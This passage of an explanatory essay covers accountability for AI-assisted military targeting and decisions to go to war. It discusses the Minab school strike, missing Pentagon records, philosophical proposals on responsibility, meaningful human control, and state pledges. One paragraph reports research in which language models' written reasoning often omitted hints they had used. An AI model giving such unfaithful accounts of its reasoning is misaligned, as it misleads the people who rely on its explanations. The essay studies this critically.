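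Members of Congress have tried to force the Pentagon to publish its findings. In June, some senators sought to withhold travel money from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, until he submitted the investigation, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the November midterms at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon can put off that deadline by continuing to say that the investigation is not complete.

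In late November, the government had still not given the cause of the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by The Atlantic. None of the published accounts mentions anyone being punished.

The families have had one hearing, in Iran. Tehran Times' *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US* reports that a Tehran court heard their claim for damages against the American government, the president and Israeli leaders. The defendants did not appear, and the judge had not yet given a verdict. An expert witness testified that using AI did not relieve people of their duty to verify targets. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet that relays Iranian state media, reports in *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) that Iran has also started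 proceedings in the United States and four European countries. A judgment in Tehran would be difficult to enforce, and the courts abroad may refuse to hear a case against a foreign state.

### Missing records of AI use

In March 2026, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped to identify the school as a target. The Pentagon may be unable to answer the same question about many other strikes. In February 2024, Centcom's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that AI had helped to find targets for more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. The Pentagon has also said that it could not determine whether its forces had used AI in earlier strikes. An armed force can apparently know that it used AI in a campaign without knowing which strikes it was used for.

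Part of the reason is that nobody requires the Pentagon to keep track. Military Times reports that the Pentagon's annual reports to Congress on civilian casualties must cover investigations and efforts to reduce harm, but need not specify whether AI contributed to an incident. At the September hearing, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch said that information about military AI had often come from journalists and whistleblowers rather than governments. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked how much, if at all, the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Without such checks, nobody can calculate an error rate for Maven or compare it with the rate for human planners.

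The Pentagon has also lost people who might have kept these records. After an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, the Biden administration expanded the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. In May 2026, the department's inspector general reviewed how it was carrying out its civilian-harm plan and found that staff had left or moved to other jobs, funding had ended for a platform to manage data on civilian harm, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. People with direct knowledge of the cuts told the Los Angeles Times that several teams lost about 90% of their staff and that Centcom's team fell from ten people to one.

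No one on these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. It is unclear whether one would have caught the error, but the school had a website, so someone mapping the civilian buildings around the base would have had a reasonable chance of noticing it.

The Kabul strike was recorded well enough that the review could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and what they had assumed, as War on the Rocks points out. Even so, the Pentagon decided in December 2021 not to punish anyone for the strike.

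### What the cases have in common

The armed forces in these cases rarely punished the operators, which counts to some extent against the worry that operators will become moral crumple zones. Petrov received the only known reprimand, and it was for his paperwork. However, most of these inquiries were internal, and an armed force has reasons to protect its crews, especially when the dead are foreigners. Operators might fare worse before an outside court or after a disaster that embarrassed their government. The inquiries rarely punished more senior people either.

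Most of the obstacles to accountability also differed from the one Matthias described. Aegis and Patriot did not learn from experience, and the Minab error seems to have started with an old database entry. Only Lavender, if the officers' account is accurate, depended heavily on a learning machine's inferences about individuals. In the other cases, investigators were able to find out what had gone wrong, or probably could have. Governments then kept the findings secret, spread the fault across several organisations or decided that nobody deserved punishment. More transparent software would help in a future case like Lavender, but it would not have made Carlucci approve the letter of censure or the Pentagon publish its report on Minab.

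These cases are not a fair sample of machine advice because the public mainly hears about disasters and famous near misses. We therefore can't use them to estimate how often such systems are wrong or how often people correctly overrule them. They also provide much more evidence about choosing targets than about starting wars. The Vincennes, the Patriot units, Lavender and Maven all operated after fighting had begun or leaders had decided to fight. RYaN and the 1983 satellite warning bore on whether to start a nuclear war, but neither led to one. There is no publicly documented case of a government going to war because a machine estimated that an attack was coming. The reporting on Maven concerns how the United States chose its targets in Iran, not how it decided to attack.

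## Proposals for making sure that someone can answer

In most of these cases, investigators could work out what had gone wrong, but nobody had agreed beforehand to explain it or put it right. Some philosophers propose that a particular person accept responsibility, either before anyone uses the system or after it does harm. Other proposals would change how a government reaches the decision, so that the person who approves a strike knows more about the advice and investigators have less to reconstruct.

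### Accepting blame, or accepting a duty to explain

Marc Champagne thinks it is contradictory to call responsibility gaps harmless. To close them, he and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a senior commander agree, as a condition of her post, to take the blame and any punishment for whatever the autonomous weapons under her command might do. They call this "blank check" responsibility and compare it to consenting to an operation, where the patient gives up the right to complain about the risks she has accepted. In the border case, the defence minister might sign such an agreement when she buys the warning system.

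The philosopher Maximilian Kiener rejected this proposal in 2022 because blame is a response to a fault. A minister who tested the system properly and was unlucky is not at fault, even if she signed, while one who bought it without reading the test reports is to blame whether she signed or not. The law sometimes punishes people without proof of fault, but mostly for minor offences that carry little stigma. The minister also cannot know when she signs what she might later have to answer for.

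Kiener proposes that people instead accept answerability, an obligation to explain to those harmed what happened. They may then also have a duty to apologise and take precautions against a repeat. Answerability is close to what earlier sections called accountability. A person can take it on just by saying so, even after the harm has occurred, much as she can take on an obligation by making a promise.

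Kiener's argument relies mainly on a comparison with promises. The philosopher David Owens thinks promises bind people because it is good for us to have some control over what others owe us. Someone who has received a promise can insist that it be kept or release the person who made it. Kiener thinks victims have a similar interest. The 140 families want an explanation, but they also want somebody to owe them one, so that the deaths are not treated merely as compensation claims. He argues that if this interest in control is enough to explain why promises bind, it should also explain why accepting responsibility does.

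Kiener limits the power to accept responsibility to people who took part in developing or using the system, because an offer from a stranger would mean little to the families and might insult them. An offer means more the closer the person was to the outcome and the more she contributed to it. The prime minister was closest to the strike, but the statistician who chose the base rate may have contributed more to the 82%.

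People may decline to accept responsibility, which is an obvious weakness. Kiener replies that accepting it can be a duty when the harm is severe and no one else can do so meaningfully, and that governments can make it a condition of certain jobs. That seems fair, since explaining is a much lighter burden than being punished. When appointed, a head of intelligence could agree to account to parliament for any strike that relied on the agency's estimates. But if the agency kept no record of how the system reached 82%, its head could not explain the figure to the families, despite the duty to do so.

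More recently, Kiener has argued in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, so the difficulty is that too many people are responsible. This view fits the border case better, because the families could turn to a prime minister, an agency, a supplier or a foreign ministry, but each would send them to the next. If one official had agreed in advance to answer first, the families would not be passed along in this way, and everyone else would still be responsible.

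### Designers and vicarious responsibility

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze thinks the people who design autonomous systems ought to take responsibility for what their systems do, even though they are far from the eventual harm and work in teams so large that each person's part is small. The reason is that designers are morally entangled with their systems. This is a form of vicarious responsibility, in which one person answers for what another person or thing has done.

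Parents often take responsibility for harm that may not be their fault. If a small child breaks a neighbour's window, the mother apologises and pays for the glass, even if she supervised the child well. Sparrow also compared programmers to parents, but he did so to excuse them, and he meant parents whose children have left home. A warning system that still depends on its supplier for updates looks more like the small child.

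Kiener argues that accepting responsibility creates the duty to explain. Goetze argues that designers already have a duty to accept responsibility, and that a designer who refuses is failing in that duty. This responsibility is best understood as explanation and repair, not blame. In the border case, the company's engineers would help find out why an exercise looked like an attack, tell the families what they learned, and correct the indicator.

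The company's lawyers would probably object, fearing that a court would treat an apology as a confession. The law can partly address this, as in England, where an apology does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence. A harder question is how far the entanglement extends. An engineer who designed the attack indicator has a close connection to the false alarm, but one who designed the map display does not. If a ministry builds its system on a general language model, the model's developers would be entangled with thousands of uses they know nothing about.

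### The moral gambit

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard return to blame, but attach more conditions to it than Champagne and Tonkens do. Designers, developers and users know that an autonomous weapon may do things none of them intended. If they go ahead, they take what Taddeo and Blanchard call a moral gambit. They hope nothing unforeseen will happen, and accept in advance that they will deserve blame if it does and praise if the results are good. They must not be ordered to take the gambit, and they must understand the system well enough to know what they are accepting.

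Taddeo and Blanchard allow a person to accept blame for a machine's unforeseen choices only when the weapon is non-lethal. With lethal weapons, that person would be gambling with other people's lives. Civilians are immune from deliberate attack, and soldiers may give up that protection in war only on the understanding that the enemy will target them intentionally and by shared rules. An unforeseen choice by a machine breaks that understanding.

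The prime minister's strike is lethal, but it hits what she aimed at, and only the estimate behind it was unpredictable, so the ban does not strictly apply to her. The reason for the ban still applies, and more strongly than in war, because the neighbour's soldiers were at peace and had accepted no risk. A leader who says "I take full responsibility" before ordering a strike does not protect those soldiers or make the strike easier to justify, though she may sound brave.

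Kiener's objection also applies to the gambit. Someone who takes a reasonable risk is not at fault when it goes wrong, and someone who takes an unreasonable one is to blame for taking it, whether or not she accepted responsibility beforehand. The useful part of the proposal is the requirement that she be informed. Taddeo and Blanchard want armed forces to buy models whose workings people can follow, keep procurement records that decision-makers can see, and set up a procedure for identifying mistakes and compensating for them. An official who had to sign for a system under those conditions would at least have a reason to ask how it can fail.

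### An oversight body in the crisis cell

Sienknecht, in *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, deals directly with decisions to start a war. Nobody can assign responsibility for an AI system's contribution to the system itself, which is not a moral agent, or to any one person, because the system is opaque and many people worked on it. She proposes proxy responsibility, in which one actor takes responsibility for decisions made by another actor, or by a machine, that cannot bear it. *Proxy Responsibility for AI-based Decisions in the Resort-to-Force* (2025) describes the proxy as a substitute for the missing human actor. Ministers could question an analyst who wrote a warning, and the proxy would take the analyst's place when software produces the warning.

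Sienknecht proposes building an AI oversight body into the decision-making process, to create the conditions under which it makes sense to hold individuals responsible by proxy. A government cannot create those conditions simply by appointing someone on the morning of a crisis. According to Erskine and Miller, the oversight body would be advisory.

In the border case, a member of this body might have studied the system's sources and test results for months before the crisis. She would tell the prime minister how often the launcher indicator had gone off during exercises, and ask whether anyone had checked if an exercise was under way. Afterwards she would have to explain what the system contributed. She would deserve blame only if she had done her own job badly, for example by never asking for the test results.

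The oversight body's members could check the data, the error rates and the settings, but they might be no more able than anyone else to explain why the software's output was 82% and not 75%. A prime minister might also defer to the body, and ask fewer questions after hearing that it had cleared the estimate than if she had only seen the estimate on a screen. The member should therefore tell her what the body could not check, rather than give a general clearance.

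### Scapegoats

One objection to all these proposals is that a person who accepts blame she does not deserve is a scapegoat, even if she volunteers. This objection defeats the blank cheque and most of the moral gambit. It is weaker against the proposals by Kiener, Goetze and Sienknecht, because a person can explain, apologise or help with repairs without having done anything wrong.

The public may not respect the distinction. In the hospital experiments described earlier, participants blamed the nurse just as much when her superiors had set the system up badly. An official who publicly explains a needless war will attract anger, and her government may be glad to let her take the blame.

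One safeguard is to investigate everyone else even after one person has accepted responsibility. Lord Carrington resigned as British foreign secretary in 1982, after his department had failed to foresee Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands. An official inquiry followed anyway and concluded that the government was not to blame for Argentina's decision to invade. The other is to have people undertake to answer only for what is within their powers. The member of the oversight body can answer for what she told the crisis cell about the system, but not for the strike, because an adviser has no power to stop it.

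### Meaningful human control

Even a perfect arrangement for answering afterwards would not have kept the 140 people alive. Many governments and campaigners therefore ask for "meaningful human control" over military AI. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons and often suggests a person watching a screen with a hand near the switch. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a more exact sense in 2018, building on Fischer and Ravizza's idea that a responsible person's decisions respond to reasons. They set two conditions:

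- **Tracking:** the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that are relevant to those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

The warning system in the border case fails the first condition. The exercise notice was a decisive reason not to strike, but the system would have shown 82% with or without it, because nobody had connected the foreign ministry's records to it. The system also did not account for how the prime minister weighs a mistaken strike against a missed attack.

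An agency can test for this in peacetime by entering an exercise notice and checking whether the estimate falls. Suppose that 60% of launcher movements for exercises come with a notice, and that 5% of real attackers send a false one as cover. A notice is then 12 times as likely before an exercise as before an attack, so an estimated 82% chance of attack should drop to about 28%. If it stays at 82%, the estimate does not reflect evidence that everyone in the crisis cell would care about. The agency can then change the system's settings to treat a mistaken strike as ten times as bad as a missed attack, instead of four times, and check that the strike drops from the top of the list.

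The second condition fails because no one person meets both parts of it. The statistician understood the base rate but had no idea that anyone would hold her responsible for a war, while the prime minister knew that she would have to answer for the war but did not understand the system. Bringing them together is not quite enough, since the same person must meet both parts, as a well-briefed member of an oversight body might.

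Neither condition requires someone to supervise the system while it runs. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, also argues that people can establish meaningful control beforehand, by setting parameters and limiting where they deploy a system, and that such control does not always require oversight during operation. For software that gives advice, the parameters would cover what it may recommend. A government could decide that the software may not rank a strike first while the expected attack is more than two hours away and nobody has checked for an exercise. That rule would have changed the list in the border case without anyone watching the software.

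Control in this sense does not guarantee a good decision. A system that tracked the reasons of a government eager for war would recommend war, but it would be clear that the reasons were the government's.

### Giving the approver reasons

Schmidt, Baum and colleagues think an explanation can close the responsibility gap. They consider a case in which the system recommends one thing and the person in the loop favours another. If the system gives no reasons, she can't tell whether its recommendation reflects something she missed or a mistake. Whatever she does, she is partly guessing, so she does not fully meet the knowledge condition. They conclude that the system should give her the kind of reasons one person would give another, because a list of numerical weights would not help her.

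One such reason is "The launchers have left their base and two fuel convoys are following them." It would have helped the prime minister more than the 82% did, because somebody in the room might have pointed out that launchers also leave their base for exercises.

The stated reason may have had little to do with the output. Software that explains another program's results usually builds a simpler approximation of that program, which can be wrong in the unusual cases that matter. A language model generates its explanation in much the same way as its answer, as a plausible continuation of the text. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the correct answer to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where the model had evidently used it, and DeepSeek R1's did in about 39%. Newer models have replaced both, and may do better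 or worse.

A false explanation can be worse than none, since a minister who has heard convincing reasons for a number will trust it more. One way for her officials to check an explanation is to remove the stated reason from the data and run the system again. If the system gives launchers as the reason for an 80% estimate, and the estimate is still 80% without them, the launchers did not produce it.

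She can also check separately whether each reason is true. For example, she can find out whether two fuel convoys are on the road without knowing how the software works. If they are, she has a reason of her own, which she can later give to parliament. But she then has to estimate the probability of an attack from those reasons alone, because the software's 82% may be based on something else.

Part of the calculation can be transparent. A neural network may be the best way to find launchers in satellite images, but combining the alerts takes only a base rate, some error rates and a judgement about how much the sources overlap. An agency could do that step in a spreadsheet that any minister's adviser could follow.

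### Five changes to the procedure

Some easier measures would help whichever philosophical view is right, and the earlier worked example shows what each would catch. In that example, two indicators have fired and the screen shows 69%, but both indicators use the same satellite image, so the correct figure is about 4.5%. Suppose also that the supplier's default threshold of 50% puts a strike at the top of the list.

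| Measure | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A named official sets and signs the threshold | A default that treats a mistaken strike and a missed attack as equally bad | That the 69% is wrong |
| The screen shows the base rate and any shared sources | Two alerts counted from one image | Anything outside the system, such as an exercise notice |
| The agency logs every alert and setting | An indicator with more false alarms than the supplier claimed | The first mistake, if it comes early |
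| The procedure requires a delay | An exercise that a telephone call would reveal | Nothing can wait if missiles are minutes away |
| Staff have a recorded right to refuse | Doubts that an analyst has but would not otherwise voice | A flaw that nobody has noticed |

The official who signs the threshold should be a minister, or someone who answers to one, because the choice is about whose lives to risk. She should sign a statement of what the threshold means in words. For a threshold of 80%, it would say roughly, "If we get five warnings at this level, I accept one needless strike in order to stop four attacks." If she is unwilling to sign that sentence, that is a reason to reconsider the threshold. With an 80% threshold, the 69% estimate in the example would no longer lead to a recommendation to strike.

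If the government published the threshold, the neighbour would know how far it could go. The government would therefore have to keep the threshold secret, perhaps giving a copy to a parliamentary committee. The official may also choose 99% to protect herself, since people will trace a mistaken strike to her signature more easily than a missed attack. An inquiry should therefore be as ready to question her after a missed attack as after a mistaken strike.

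The screen could show the evidence separately from the base rate. In the example, one alert multiplies the odds of an attack by 47.5, whatever they were before. A minister who sees that figure can ask her advisers for the result under different base rates. She will then know that analysts disagree, even if she does not know which base rate to believe.

Besides helping an inquiry, logs could let the agency check the system's false alarm rate within a year, even if no attack occurs. Wars are too rare to test the system's calibration on, but false alarms are frequent enough to count. An indicator that fires on 2% of quiet days will produce about seven false alerts in a year of tension. If the log shows 36, the true rate is closer to 10%. Two alerts would then put the chance of an attack at only about 8%, even if they were independent.

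A log is useful afterwards only if it records which software version was running, who had changed its settings, what the leader saw and how long she looked at it. Erskine and Miller describe the political scientist Sarah Logan's concern that AI will displace the minutes and memoranda that democracies normally produce before going to war. The British inquiry into the invasion of Iraq had such documents to work from. Logan looks to the rules of evidence in international criminal law, which let courts apportion accountability when internal records are missing and some facts remain uncertain. Those rules would be a sensible fallback if a government kept no logs or destroyed them.

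A simple calculation supports delay. Suppose the estimate is 82% for an attack within 24 hours, and a real attack is equally likely to come at any time in that period. Waiting an hour carries about a 3.4% risk that the missiles arrive before the hour is up. The chance of a false alarm is 18%, so if an hour of telephone calls would uncover nine false alarms in ten, waiting has about a 16% chance of preventing a needless strike. Even if the two mistakes are equally bad, the expected benefit of waiting is almost five times the expected harm. If a mistaken strike is four times as bad as waiting too long, the expected benefit is about 19 times the expected harm.

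These figures assume that a strike would be just as effective an hour later. They also assume that the calls are reliable, although attackers have sometimes used exercises as cover, as Egypt did in 1973. If the attack were ten minutes away, the calculation would be very different. But a government can have a rule for cases where there is time, and in the border case there was a day.

Delay helps only if someone in the room disagrees. The international relations scholar Yee-Kuang Heng, whose work Erskine and Miller summarise, proposes that governments train decision-makers to question groupthink and reorganise the settings in which they meet. A recorded right to refuse would serve the same purpose for more junior staff. A duty officer could decline to confirm a warning and pass it up with his written objection. If his superiors overruled him, the record would make them responsible. Petrov,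 by contrast, had to act on his own judgement and was later reprimanded over his paperwork.

The record would also show whether officers can use the right in practice. If they confirm every warning for two years, including dozens of false ones, either they have no time to check or they are afraid to object.

Of the five proposals, only the delay would probably have prevented the war in the border case, because the crucial missing information was a notice that never entered the system. A signed threshold might also have prevented it if the official had set the threshold above 82%. With the others, the inquiry would mainly have known whom to ask.

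### What states have promised

Most of the promises governments have made concern nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that decisions to use them should remain under human control. The United States had adopted this policy in 2022 and made a joint pledge with Britain and France that year at a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Erskine and Miller find very little desire anywhere to hand the decision to a machine, although automatic retaliation could in principle strengthen deterrence.

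Beyond nuclear weapons, states have concentrated on what happens in battle. The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in The Hague in February 2023, led to an American-sponsored declaration that 51 countries had signed by that November. It deals largely with weapons and the law on how to fight. The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" that 61 states supported. The blueprint mentions miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict as risks, and refers to the UN Charter, which governs when states may use force.

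The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, went less well. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its principles, and that the United States and China did not.

The UN General Assembly has moved in a similar direction. In 2023 it adopted resolution 78/241 on lethal autonomous weapons. In December 2024, through resolution 79/239, it asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI in other areas, and he reported in June 2025. In late 2025 it adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, which the United States and Russia voted against.

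As of the end of 2026, none of these texts is legally binding. The agreement between Biden and Xi was a political statement with no means of verification, and Biden left office two months later. The agreement still has some value, because a government that wanted to automate a launch would have to break a public promise, but that value is limited because hardly anyone wanted to automate one.

Erskine and Miller argue that promising to keep a human in the loop "is not enough", because such promises barely cover the advice that reaches that human. The system in the border case would satisfy most of them, since a person made the decision and no machine fired anything. Even if the prime minister had been deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, based on an estimate she could neither understand nor check, her state could truthfully have said that the decision remained under human control.

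They give several reasons why negotiators overlook AI systems that advise governments. Software that drafts assessments does not look like a weapon, and much of it also has civilian uses. Governments discuss in secret whether to go to war, and they do not want outsiders to regulate those discussions. Diplomats have also found it easy to put the issue off because the danger is still mostly a forecast.

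Two of the texts go a little further than the objection suggests. In the wording that Erskine and Miller quote, American policy requires human involvement both in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use and in any action "critical to informing" it, and the Seoul blueprint is similar. An estimate can inform a decision, so a strict reading would require human involvement in producing the estimate as well as in acting on it. Neither text specifies the kind of involvement, so it might be enough for an analyst to forward the 82% estimate without checking it.

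A promise about who decides also doesn't change the pressures on that person. Erskine and Miller point out that AI may make mobile missiles and submarines easier to find, leaving leaders less confident that their own forces would survive an attack. In the threshold formula, that fear increases the harm assigned to a missed attack. Suppose a leader at first considers a mistaken strike four times as bad as a missed attack, then comes to consider a missed attack ten times as bad as she did before. Her threshold falls from 80% to about 29%. She would still have full control of the decision, but she would be far more likely to strike by mistake.

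States could go further and agree that a minister must sign any threshold for recommending force, or that leaders must see the base rate and the sources behind a warning. Verification would be very difficult, because no state will let a rival inspect its crisis cell. But verification matters less here than it does for missile limits, which may leave a country worse off if its neighbour cheats. A country benefits from showing its own prime minister where an estimate came from, whatever its neighbour does.
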